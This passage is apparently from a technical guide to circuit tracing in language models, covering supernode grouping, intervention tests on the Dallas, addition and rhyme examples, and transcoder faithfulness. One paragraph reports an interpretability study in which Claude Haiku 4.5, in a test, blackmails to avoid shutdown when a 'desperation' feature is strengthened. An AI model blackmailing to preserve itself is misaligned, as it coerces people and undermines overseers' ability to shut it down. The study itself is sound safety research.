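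Published versions of the Dallas example differ in how finely they divide the circuit. Lin describes it in four steps: Dallas, Texas, capital and Austin. The annotated graph from the circuit-tracer paper has five groups and seven separate nodes. Both are reasonable, but a reader who counted the boxes to find how many steps the model takes would get a different answer from each.

### Why Anthropic grouped by hand

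Anthropic's researchers first tried to group features automatically. They clustered them by their decoder vectors, which represent what each feature writes, and by the graph's adjacency matrix, which represents how the features connect. In 2025, they concluded that no automatic method could cover the range of groupings they needed for their claims.

The Texas cities feature suggests a reason. A person groups features on different grounds from one claim to the next, or even for two groups in the same diagram, but clustering by one fixed measure gives only one set of groups. Decoder vectors are also the same on every prompt, so they can't reflect that only the first letter of "digital" matters in an acronym. *ADAG* and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) have since proposed more elaborate automatic methods.

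Ameisen and colleagues call grouping by hand "inherently somewhat subjective" and say that it probably loses information. They didn't measure how coherent their groups are, and they leave readers to judge for themselves. Readers can only do that if they can see the features in each group, so anyone who publishes a diagram should also publish the annotated graph behind it.

### Building the groups in the viewer

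According to Patel and colleagues, people who trace circuits by hand often search backwards from the output. For the Dallas prompt, the procedure could go like this:

1. Write down the question the diagram should answer, such as whether the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. This determines which features can share a box.
2. Select the "Austin" logit and go through its strongest inputs in the second pane. Read the evidence for each feature, label it, and pin it if it seems relevant to the question.
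3. Select each pinned feature and do the same with its inputs. Continue back to the prompt's tokens, or until error nodes supply most of the input. Include features that suppress others.
4. Merge pinned nodes that play the same role, starting with the obvious cases. For each merger, note which ground it rests on. If a feature is active at several positions, decide for each position separately.
5. Name each group after what all its members have in common on this prompt. If the only accurate name is long or needs an "or", the group may contain two roles.
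6. Open the members one at a time and compare their edges. Look for members that suppress each other, members with opposite effects on the same later node, and members whose main inputs or outputs are different from everyone else's.
7. Split groups that fail this comparison. Merge two groups if their members have the same neighbours and the question doesn't depend on the difference between them.
8. Go back to the full graph and look at the most influential nodes that are still unpinned. Add them, or write down why they don't belong.

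The last step, a backward search, can change the result because it follows the person's expectations. Someone looking for Texas will open features that might be about Texas and may skip a stronger feature with an unfamiliar label. The finished diagram doesn't show which features the person skipped.

When it isn't clear whether a feature belongs in a group, it is better to leave it on its own. A separate node makes the diagram slightly more crowded, but readers can see it and disagree with the decision to keep it separate. If the feature is grouped, most readers won't know there was a decision to make.

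### Groups that go wrong

The features in a group have to have the same sign of effect on each later node that the explanation mentions, including alternative answers. In the Michael Jordan graph, "say a sport" features and basketball features both raise the "basketball" logit, but the "say a sport" features also raise "football", while the basketball features lower it. Someone who checked only the edges to "basketball" would miss this difference and could put them all in one "sports" group.

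A group that contains both a cause and its consequence is harder to notice, because causes normally promote their consequences. In the addition graph, lookup features for 6 + 9 feed features for sums that end in 5. Both promote numbers ending in 5, so someone could easily put them in one supernode with that name. This would hide the step where the model combines the two digits.

A low external share is a useful warning here because it means that a member gets most of its input from within the group. Amplification also produces a low external share, so the person grouping the features needs to compare the texts on which they are active. Early and late members of an amplification chain are active on much the same texts, whereas a consequence is often active on texts where its cause isn't. For example, a "Texas" feature should be active on passages about Houston, where a "Dallas" feature should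 not be.

Arrows in both directions between two groups are another warning sign. Individual nodes can't form a loop, but groups can if each has members at several layers. For example, the Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other in the per-layer graph, so a graph with one box for each place would show "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" activating each other. Splitting both groups into early and late parts would restore the order of events.

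Researchers sometimes merge cause and consequence deliberately. For the start of the basketball path, Ameisen and colleagues made one supernode from features sensitive to "Michael", a layer-1 feature for the full name "Michael Jordan", features for other celebrities, and features with unrelated second meanings. This grouping is enough to support their claim that one path starts at the athlete's name and another at "plays" and "sport". It can't explain how the model recognises the name, because the supernode contains every step of that process.

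A group's name can also be broader than its members. A "say during" group contains only the features active on one prompt, and a different prompt might use entirely different ones, but the name suggests a general mechanism. One way to check the name is to apply the label test from the previous section to the whole group, using new texts that fit the name. If no member is active on half of them, the name is too broad.

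Grouping features into a supernode with a broad name, such as "desperation", can hide differences that matter for safety. Goel and colleagues examined several similar-looking features related to desperation in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Strengthening one of them led the model to blackmail, but strengthening any of the others had no effect. The features' downstream connections suggested that this one was related to acting on desperation and the others only to discussing it.

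The most tempting mistake is to group features to fit the explanation you expect. Almost everyone who opens the Dallas graph expects to find Texas. If the graph has one clear Texas feature and nine weak ones for southern states, oil or cattle, it is easy to put all ten in a "Texas" supernode. Because the edge formula adds up the sources, each added feature can make the expected step look more important.

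To test for this, the person can remove every member whose passages and tokens don't support the group's name and recalculate the edges. If the clear Texas feature supplies 0.25 of the input to "say Austin" and the nine others supply 0.03 each, the edge falls from 0.52 to 0.25, so the route through Texas remains at about half its apparent strength. If the edge had depended entirely on the doubtful members, the graph would give no good reason to draw a "Texas" box.

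## Testing supernodes by intervention

The arrows around a "Texas" supernode describe the local replacement model, not the original model, even if every feature in the group fits the name. The two models match on the Dallas prompt because error terms make up any difference between them, so the transcoders may reach the right values through a different mechanism. To check, a person changes the supernode's features in the original model, reruns the prompt and compares the result with what the graph implies.

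*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example of a transcoder that computes a layer's output by a different method than the layer uses. The layer takes the absolute value of each number in its input separately. Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs mixed with one recurring input, [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …]. The transcoder learned a feature for that specific input because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three. The layer has no such feature, so a person who found it in a graph could wrongly conclude that the model had memorised the input.

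The transcoder and the layer give the same output on the recurring input, but a small change to that input can make their outputs differ. Suppose the learned feature adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and writes the result in all three places. On the recurring input it writes 1, 1, 1, which is correct. If the first number drops to 0.5, the feature writes 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, while the real layer returns 0.5, 1, 1.

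Olah describes the note as very preliminary. He argues that transcoders can't go arbitrarily wrong because they have to match the true residual stream after every layer, which leaves them little room to use a different method from the model's. Cross-layer transcoders probably benefit less from this constraint, because one of their features can write to layers far beyond the one it reads from.

Interventions help because their effects are measured in the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this point about the Dallas test, where the effects implied by the transcoder would tend not to appear if it had misrepresented the computation. The test is only partly independent of the transcoder, which also supplies the vectors that the person changes.

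### Constrained and iterative patching

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and a supernode can contain features from several, so the person has to choose a range of layers to change. Ameisen and colleagues mainly use a method they call constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record the feature activations, the MLP outputs and the attention patterns.
2. Choose the features, a factor M by which to multiply their activations, and a range of layers.
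3. For each layer in the range, work out how much the features' contribution changes and add that to the recorded MLP output.
4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these new values and run the rest of the model from the last layer of the range, with attention patterns fixed.
5. Compare the later features and the logits with their original values.

For a single feature, step 3 is:

```
new output(ℓ) = y(ℓ) + (M − 1) · a · W_dec(ℓ)
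```

Here y(ℓ) is the recorded MLP output at layer ℓ, a is the feature's original activation, and W_dec(ℓ) is the vector the feature writes to that layer. Setting M to 0 removes, or ablates, the feature, and setting it to −1 reverses its sign. MLPs inside the range can't respond to the change because the method holds their outputs fixed, but those after the range compute normally.

Iterative patching lets the effects spread inside the range as well:

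1. Change the chosen features at the first layer of the range.
2. Use the transcoder to recalculate the features at the next layer, which may change or become active for the first time.
3. Repeat this to the end of the range, keeping the chosen features at their set values.
4. Put the resulting residual stream back into the original model and run the remaining layers.

Iterative patching captures more of a feature's effect, at least according to the replacement model, but errors accumulate because the transcoder encodes and decodes the activity repeatedly. Ameisen and colleagues consider constrained patching better for testing the edges of a graph because it limits indirect effects. The circuit-tracer library uses iterative patching by default, and Hanna and colleagues also list constrained patching and direct-effects patching among its options. Two people who steer the same features by the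 same factor can therefore get different results if they use different modes, so a published test should state which mode was used.

The simple method of running the model normally and adding the feature's change at every layer it writes to can count the effect twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer-1 feature writes 4 to layer 2 and 3 to layer 3. In the original model, layer 3 writes 2 of its 3 only because it reads what layer 2 wrote. To remove the feature, the simple method subtracts 4 at layer 2. Layer 3 then writes 1 instead of 3, and the method subtracts another 3, leaving −2. The total falls by 9, although the feature contributed only 7. Constrained patching subtracts 3 from the recorded 3 at layer 3, so the total falls by 7.

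### Three tests of the Dallas graph

Lin demonstrated Neuronpedia's steering on "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", with these results:

| Change | New answer |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "capital" group | Texas |
| Suppress the "Texas" group | Albany, the capital of New York |
| Add a California feature | Sacramento |

Lin calls the results strong evidence for the circuit but not proof. He doesn't give the steering strengths or the patching mode.

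The answer "Texas" suggests that the "capital" group supplies the request for a capital and that the model can still identify the state without it. But if "Texas" was already a likely answer, weakening "Austin" by any means could have moved "Texas" into first place. One can check this by looking at the original ranking and suppressing other features that support "Austin". "Texas" already ranked fourth for the wording Hanna and colleagues used, but it may rank differently for Lin's prompt.

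When the "Texas" features were strongly suppressed, the model answered "Albany", which suggests that this group determines which state's capital the model names. The model still named a capital, as one would expect if "capital" and "Texas" are separate parts of the circuit. The graph does not explain why the answer was New York's capital. Strong suppression may do more than remove information about Texas, because the reversed vectors may happen to point toward something else. The result also doesn't show whether the shortcut from Dallas to Austin is too weak to produce "Austin" alone or was overwhelmed by the suppression.

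"Sacramento" is the most specific result. Almost any damage to the model could replace "Austin" with another word, but few changes should produce the capital of the state whose feature was added. The result suggests that later layers can combine any state with a request for its capital. However, the California feature might promote "Sacramento" directly. This is more of a concern because Lin recommends looking for such features in the later layers, where output features are common. Adding the same feature to a prompt about, say, a state's largest city would test this. If the model still answers "Sacramento", the original result is weak evidence of how it finds capitals.

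Hanna and colleagues ran a version of this test on Gemma-2-2B. They multiplied the "Texas" features at the word "Dallas" by −4, set California features from the Oakland prompt to 10 times their original value, and constrained the change to layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. "San" came second at 11%, perhaps as the start of San Francisco or San Diego, so the California features may have promoted Californian places in general as well as the capital.

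Some details in the report of this test are inconsistent or unclear. The prompt is worded differently in the text and the figure. The figure's caption describes the "Texas" features as ablated, which usually means set to zero, but the text gives the factor of −4. Three of the six features in the linked "Texas" group are in layers 4, 7 and 14. A change limited to layers 16 to 21 could include these three if they came from cross-layer transcoders, but not if they came from per-layer transcoders, as Neuronpedia's listing implies, because they would then write nothing in those layers.

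### Addition and an answer of 91

The addition graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku supports more precise predictions. For 36+59, one path calculates the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing a last-digit feature should therefore change the last digit and leave the answer in the nineties.

Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of each group of features in turn. Suppressing the feature for a final 6 weakened the whole last-digit path but left most of the size path unchanged, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Suppressing the feature for a final 9 made it answer 91. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number weakened the size path but not the last-digit path. This is good evidence that the model uses separate paths for the last digit and the size.

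The researchers warn readers not to put much weight on arithmetic explanations of results like the 98. One possible explanation is that, with the 6 suppressed, the model adds the remaining 9 to itself and gets 18, so the answer ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give 92, since 6+6 is 12, but the model answered 91. The first test alone would have given no reason to doubt the explanation.

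Suppressing features further along the path made the model less certain instead of producing one wrong answer. Reversing the 6+9 lookup features spread its predictions over a range of about five numbers, and reversing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread them over a wider range.

### Effects that are almost guaranteed

If a graph has an edge from "Dallas" to "Texas", suppressing "Dallas" will nearly always weaken "Texas". Ameisen and colleagues point out that this confirms very little. The edge weight is the activation of "Dallas" multiplied by a fixed number, and the experiment changes that activation while keeping attention fixed. If the patched range ends where "Texas" reads its input, the change in the "Texas" pre-activation must be:

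```
change in h(Texas) = (M − 1) · A(Dallas → Texas)
```

In the earlier invented example, "Dallas" supplied 3.0 of the 3.3 pre-activation of "Texas", and the threshold was 1. Setting "Dallas" to zero leaves 0.3, so "Texas" turns off. A reader can calculate this from the graph without running the model.

In the Dallas graph, the real test is whether weakening "Texas" by intervening on "Dallas" also weakens "say Austin" and the answer, because these later effects depend on how the original MLPs respond. In a diagram with two boxes and one arrow, the only later effect to check is the effect on the logit.

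On the Michael Jordan prompt, suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group greatly reduced the "basketball" logit but had a comparatively small effect on the other group. If one group worked mainly through the other, suppressing the first should have had a large effect on the second. The experiment therefore supports drawing them as parallel paths to "basketball".

### Steering strength and layer range

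Setting a supernode's activations to zero often isn't enough to change the model's answer, so researchers multiply them by a negative factor, M. This changes the features' contribution in proportion to 1 − M, so a factor of −4 changes it five times as much as removing the features would.

| Features suppressed | Factor | Change relative to removal |
|---|---|---|
| Most groups in the acronym graph | −1 | 2 times |
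| Spanish features, Gemma-2-2B | −2 | 3 times |
| "Texas" features, Gemma-2-2B | −4 | 5 times |
| The group promoting A as the second letter of "DAG", acronym graph | −5 | 6 times |

When the Spanish features were suppressed throughout the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", the model continued in English with "basket for the Boston Celtics". This change of language fits the label. But all four suppression factors made the features negative, which never happens in normal use, so they put the model in a state it wouldn't reach by itself. The same concern applies to added features, because Ameisen and colleagues often set them well above their typical activation.

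The extra strength may be justified. The group promoting A contains only one feature and acts on the answer through another group, so a factor of −1 had only a minor effect. Part of a concept may also be in the error terms, which stay the same when a person changes the features. The researchers call their choice of strengths somewhat ad hoc and suspect that the experiments capture the mechanisms incompletely. But a person who keeps increasing the strength until the expected answer appears can't tell an incomplete group from an irrelevant one that eventually disrupts the model.

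The choice of layers raises a similar problem. Ameisen and colleagues usually try several ranges and report the one with the largest effect. A range that ends too early leaves out much of what a cross-layer feature writes, while one that ends too late holds fixed the layers through which the feature acts. Trying several ranges is reasonable, but it favours positive results, especially if the comparison groups don't get the same number of attempts.

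The pattern of an intervention's effect across layers can be a better test than its peak. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features act mostly through groups in layer 13 and beyond. The researchers therefore expected the effect on the answer to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the end of the intervention's layer range moved later. A disruptive change unrelated to the circuit would be less likely to produce that pattern.

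### Fixed attention and compensation

Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, and most of these experiments hold them fixed too. An experiment can therefore agree with the graph even if, in normal use, the intervention would redirect attention and produce a different answer. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) also freezes attention in its feature tests, to isolate the path through the MLPs. The paper describes its interventions as acting on "the replacement model". This could mean circuit-tracer's replacement model object, which holds the original model together with its transcoders. If it instead means a model with transcoders in place of the MLPs, the results are weaker evidence about the original model.

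Users who can write code for circuit-tracer can repeat the intervention with attention recalculated. If the model's answer changes only when attention is fixed, the supernode may still have the effect the graph implies along the paths it covers, but the graph doesn't explain how the full model would respond.

Compensation can hide a real effect. Features that were inactive may become active after the intervention and restore some of what was lost. Two paths can also support the same answer, so removing either one leaves it unchanged. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues don't require a mechanism to be necessary for the answer. If suppressing "Texas" had no effect on "Austin", the shortcut from Dallas might have been enough alone. A person could then suppress both and see whether the answer changes, preferably after writing down a prediction for this test too.

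### Measuring faithfulness over many features

Case studies tend to cover groups that somebody already found interesting, so Ameisen and colleagues ran broader checks in which they removed every feature, one at a time. Two of these checks used 20 prompts each.

The first experiment measured how much removing each feature changed the model's next-token probabilities. A feature's influence predicted this change better than its direct edge to the answer did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. This supports using influence to decide what to prune.

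The researchers then looked at the effect of each removal on later features. These effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with influence in the graph. This statistic compares two rankings, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relationship, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which features affect each other most. But the researchers used absolute values, so an edge with the wrong sign would count as a success. A ranking also contains no information about the size of the effects. Some of the agreement must come from direct effects, which the method nearly guarantees, so the correlation for indirect effects alone could be lower.

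The most demanding check made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, then compared how their internal states responded. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the responses was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. These figures fit together. If u is the original model's response and v is the replacement's, and the two have the same length, then:

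```
|v − u|² / |u|² = 2 − 2 · cosine = 2 − 1.6 = 0.4
```

This formula doesn't have to hold exactly for averages, but the averages suggest that one layer after the change, the replacement model's response is about the right size and its error is mostly in direction.

The errors compound over later layers. The direction of the predicted change gets gradually worse, and its size can become badly wrong. The researchers suspect normalisation, because the original model rescales the residual stream after a change, while the local replacement model keeps the old scale. Attention was fixed in both models, so it can't explain the difference. The graph is therefore more reliable for effects a few layers after a change than for effects in the final layers.

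Larger transcoders were slightly less faithful in some of these tests, even though they reconstruct the model's activity more accurately. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but it grew slightly faster over later layers in the largest ones.

Papers also use "faithfulness" for other measurements. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to an image generator, uses it partly to mean how accurately a transcoder reproduces an MLP's output. Transcoders matched or slightly beat sparse autoencoders on this measure in all six comparisons. But Olah's example shows that a transcoder can produce the right output through a different computation from the MLP's, so accurate reconstruction doesn't replace an intervention.

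Another test keeps only the circuit and replaces everything outside it with average values. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes such a test of sparse-autoencoder circuits for subject-verb agreement. In the small model Pythia-70M, circuits of about 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour. The circuits that the researchers interpreted were smaller and scored only 0.21, on a scale where 1 means that the circuit alone performs as well as the full model. These circuits are a different kind of graph, but a diagram of five supernodes could also score low, since whoever draws it leaves out most of the nodes.

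### Cross-layer transcoders that skip a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests faithfulness on a circuit with a known answer. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer model by hand so that it computes whether a differs from b and c differs from d, for inputs of 1 or −1:

```
Layer 0:  e = ReLU(a − b − 1)    f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
          g = ReLU(c − d − 1)    h = ReLU(d − c − 1)
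Layer 1:  i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)
```

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. The output i is positive only if both pairs differ, and it can be calculated only after layer 0 has compared the pairs.

With enough pressure toward sparsity, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without any active features in layer 1. Its layer-0 features worked like a table of input combinations and wrote the final answer directly to layer 1's output. The per-layer transcoder learned both of the model's steps, but a graph made with the cross-layer transcoder would show only one.

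The usual sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If one feature writes vectors of length 1 to four layers, the concatenated vector has length √4, or 2. Four separate features that each write one of those vectors would have a total length of 4. Extending an existing feature to later layers therefore often adds less to the penalty than adding a feature for the intermediate step.

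Ordinary steering might not reveal that the one-step graph is wrong. If someone suppresses a layer-0 feature and patches both layers, the method subtracts the final answer directly. If they patch only layer 0, the real layer 1 loses its input, so the answer disappears anyway. Both results appear to support the one-step graph. The researchers recommend instead removing what layer 0 passes to layer 1 while leaving the original inputs available. The real model then fails, which it wouldn't do if layer 1's answer came directly from the inputs.

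The evidence from real language models is less direct. The researchers trained both types of transcoder on GPT-2 Small, and only the cross-layer one had far more active features in the first layer than in later ones, often over three times as many. In cross-layer graphs of Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contribution to the answer came from the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs it built up steadily.

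They also traced how Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" as the next word in the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph contained features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Multiplying them by −0.7 changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. They found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, which made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

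The evidence from real models is preliminary, according to the abstract listed by ICML. The toy model has only 16 possible inputs, and nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma. The researchers accept that the cross-layer graph could be right about the licence and the per-layer graph wrong.

A commenter on the post argued that skipped steps matter only if they cause wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers replied that two multiplication methods can differ even if they always give the same answers. The commenter's standard may be enough for predicting answers, but it isn't enough for testing the claim that the model identifies Texas before Austin, because that claim is about the steps themselves.

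### A protocol for testing a supernode

The following procedure makes it harder to mistake general disruption for support. It uses the "Texas" group as the example.

1. Write down what should happen, including at least one effect beyond the group's immediate neighbours and at least one thing that should stay the same. For instance, "Austin" should fall, the "say a capital" group should change little, and the new answer should be another state's capital.
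2. Write down a result that would count against the explanation, such as the model answering with something that isn't a capital.
3. Choose the strength, patching mode and layer range before running the test. If these need tuning, tune them on another prompt, such as the Oakland one, and then leave them alone.
4. Run the change with a factor of 1. The result should match the unmodified model. If it doesn't, the procedure itself is changing the output.
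5. Apply the same change to random groups with the same number of active features, taken from the same layers and positions. Match the overall size of the change too, since multiplying a strongly active feature by −1 has a larger effect than multiplying a weak one.
6. Apply it to groups with about the same total influence on "Austin" but different labels.
7. Repeat the main test with attention recalculated, and with a removal (a factor of 0) as well as the chosen strength.
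8. Report every group, strength and layer range, including those that had no effect.

Step 4 adapts a control from *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026). The control passes activations through a sparse autoencoder without editing any features, to separate the effect of an edit from that of reconstruction error.

With circuit-tracer, this code reverses three of the features in the annotated "Texas" group, using the library's default iterative patching:

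```
prompt = "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is"
logits, acts = model.get_activations(prompt)

texas = [(20, 9, 15589), (19, 9, 7477), (16, 9, 25)]
M = -1.0    # use 1.0 for the check in step 4

changes = [(layer, pos, f, M * acts[layer, pos, f])
           for layer, pos, f in texas]
new_logits, new_acts = model.feature_intervention(prompt, changes)
```

Each entry gives a layer, a position and a feature number. The model has to use the same transcoders as the graph, or the feature numbers will refer to different features.

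Random groups show whether the effect is larger than one would get from changing any similar set of features. If the "Texas" group lowers "Austin" more than all of 19 random groups do, the chance of that happening with a group no different from the others is 1 in 20. But most active features have little influence on the answer, so this is an easy comparison to win. Groups of equal influence are a better test of the label, and work on automatic grouping uses a similar control. They should also lower "Austin", so the person has to look at what replaces it:

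| Measurement | "Texas" group | Random groups | Equal influence, other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Austin" | Falls | Changes little | Falls |
| "say a capital" group | Changes little | Changes little | May fall |
| New answer | Another state's capital | Usually none | No consistent pattern of other capitals |

These are only predictions. If intervening on groups with other labels also produces capitals of other states, the test hasn't shown that the "Texas" group has a special role in choosing the state, even if intervening on that group greatly lowers "Austin".

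Fixing the settings in advance also matters when comparing published scores. Miller and colleagues (cited in Ameisen et al.) found that circuit faithfulness scores can depend heavily on seemingly small details of how researchers remove components.

If the predicted effect doesn't appear, a researcher can try a stronger factor or add related features, but should report this as a second, exploratory test and make the same changes to the control groups. If "Austin" becomes less likely only at a factor of −5, and steering the random groups at −5 also makes it less likely, the experiment doesn't support the "Texas" supernode. The graph may still be right, because compensation or a missing feature could have hidden the effect. But the arrow from "Texas" to the answer remains untested in the original model, and the published diagram should mark it as untested.

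## Testing the explanation on other prompts

An intervention on the "Texas" group provides evidence about one prompt. People usually want to make a wider claim, for example that the model finds state capitals by identifying the state first. A single graph can't establish that, because its active features, error terms and attention patterns are all specific to one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. They got satisfying insight from their graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as a biased sample.

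### Why a supernode may not carry over

The "during" test shows that groups are hard to reuse. No single feature was active on all twelve prompts, so someone who builds a "say during" group on one prompt may find that none of its features are active on the next. The model may have used other features in the same role or reached the word by another route, or the transcoder may have missed the relevant feature. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it difficult to study how well mechanisms generalise.

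One remedy is to build the group from several prompts and test it on new ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each "during" feature is active on a quarter of suitable prompts, independently of the others. The chance that at least one member is active on a new prompt is then:

```
3 features:    1 − 0.75³  = 58%
12 features:   1 − 0.75¹² = 97%
```

A larger group is also more likely to have an active member on prompts unrelated to "during", so it needs checking on those too.

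A feature can also recur without mattering much. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in their multilingual groups, 20 (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) appeared in all three pruned graphs. Anyone who reports that a circuit recurs should therefore say which measure they used.

Moving a group from one prompt to another is a stronger test than counting shared features. The researchers took "synonym" features from an English prompt and substituted them for the "antonym" features in the prompts for each of the three languages. The model gave a synonym in the prompt's language each time. This suggests the group has the same role in all three languages, although the researchers had to set the features to six times their activation on the synonym prompt.

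Some features recur in very different texts. The lookup feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements and in an academic citation. In the citation, the model had to predict the year of a journal's volume 36, which meant adding 36 to 1959. Replacing the feature with one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. The researchers found these texts among examples that activate the feature, so they show that the feature has varied uses but not how often the model uses it for addition.

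### A planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Three later studies tested Lindsey and colleagues' account of rhyming on other models. In the original study, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. They had expected the model to improvise, with the sound and the subject combining to produce "rabbit" at the last word.

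The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a feature for "green". The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. They also made a graph for the word "like", halfway through the line, and found that the same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. Suppressing the "rabbit" features gave a line that led to "habit" instead. The model therefore seemed to choose a word in advance and write towards it.

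The researchers then injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. However, one of the successes they list for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare". The 70% figure measures how often the model follows an inserted plan. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, which is a better guide to how often the model makes its own plans. Either the transcoder lacked the features for the rest, or the model doesn't always plan.

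### The same question in other models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot prompt to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They used sparse autoencoders and counted a feature as planning only if it met two criteria:

- The feature promotes a particular future token, which must be among the top tokens for its decoder vector.
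- Suppressing the feature at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token between there and the planned one, and removes the planned token from the output.

No feature met both. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so the researchers concluded that Gemma had improvised.

The same method found planning in 13 of 60 short programming tasks that the model solves, and improvisation in 11. The other 36 got neither label. One of the planning cases was a task to sort pairs by their second element. The model wrote a comma partly because it would need the index "1" several tokens later, and suppressing the features for "1" made the model close the bracket instead.

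These criteria could miss some plans. The word "habit" may not be among the top tokens for a feature that represents a sound, and a plan that shapes only the end of a line wouldn't change the next token. The negative result is therefore good evidence against a plan for the word "habit" like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but weaker evidence against any preparation for the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planned sounds as well as planned words in the five Qwen-3 models. To count as planning, an internal representation had to cause a specific later token or concept (forward planning) and also cause the model to write a context that suits that token or concept (backward planning). For example, a model might represent "Austin" while reading "The capital of Texas", but this would not meet the second condition, because the model would write "is" next anyway.

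The researchers had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics and traced up to 100 successful rhymes per model. In the larger models, features for the rhyming sound were active at the end of the first line. Near the end of the second line, other features made the model attend back and retrieve that sound. To test this, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features and added those from another couplet. The 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which supports forward planning. For comparison, the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time without intervention.

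The test for backward planning compared the original second line with the one written under steering, both without their last word. If the model had written the steered line to lead to the new rhyme, that line should make the new rhyme easier to complete. The steered line made no clear difference. In rare cases, the 14-billion-parameter model did have a feature for a specific word just before a short phrase such as "in the night".

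In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method that needs no transcoders. They tested 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on ten families of rhymes, with 105 first lines for each family. To steer a model from one family to another, they took the difference between its average activations on the two sets of lines and added it at a single token. They then checked whether the model produced the new rhyme and whether the preceding words led up to it.

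For the second question, they deleted the couplet's first line and last word and had the model complete the rest. In one example, steering changed the second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". If the model still tends to complete "Soaring above bathed in a golden" with an "-ight" word without the first line, the wording of the second line itself makes that rhyme more likely. All 23 models completed their unsteered lines with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and the rates for steered lines were similar.

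The last two studies both include Qwen-3 models, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain why they disagree about backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place, which could hide a modest effect of the wording. They also say their rule for finding rhyme features misses many. Maar and colleagues removed both influences, so their test is more sensitive. But average activations may carry some meaning as well as sound. If "-ight" lines are often about light and night, steering could change the subject of the next line and make an "-ight" word likely without any plan to rhyme.

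| Claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku | Evidence from other models |
|---|---|
| The end of the first line affects the next rhyme through a representation formed there | Supported by Hanna and Ameisen in larger Qwen-3 models and by Maar and colleagues in all 23; Nainani and colleagues found no planning on the carrot prompt |
| The line break holds the plan | Steering there has a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B; steering at the last word works in every model |
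| The plan is a specific word | Qwen-3 mostly represents a sound; plans for specific words are rare and short-range |
| The model writes the line towards the plan | Disputed |

The most general part of the account has held up best. None of these studies tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they don't refute the original finding, but they show that we can't assume another model has a "rabbit" feature at the line break just because it rhymes.

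### Comparing graphs without naming their nodes

Labelling a graph takes so long that few people will do it for hundreds of prompts. Some researchers instead compare the shapes of graphs, which a program can measure without feature labels.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used this approach to detect mistakes in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B. For each reasoning step, they made an attribution graph, pruned it, and reduced it to a set of statistics, including the number of active features, their distribution over layers, the average and spread of their influence, how densely they connect, and the model's confidence in its output. They then trained a standard classifier on these statistics to separate correct steps from faulty ones.

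Each score below is the percent chance that the classifier ranks a random faulty step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| True/false expressions | 75.9 | 58.8 |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| School maths word problems | 70.2 | 62.6 |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors that the other methods miss, but they are still far from a practical alarm. To catch 95% of the faulty arithmetic steps, the classifier would also flag 37% of the correct ones. For true/false expressions, where only 0.2% of the steps are faulty, the false-alarm rate is 79%. In 1,000 steps, the classifier would flag about 790 correct ones to catch the two faulty ones.

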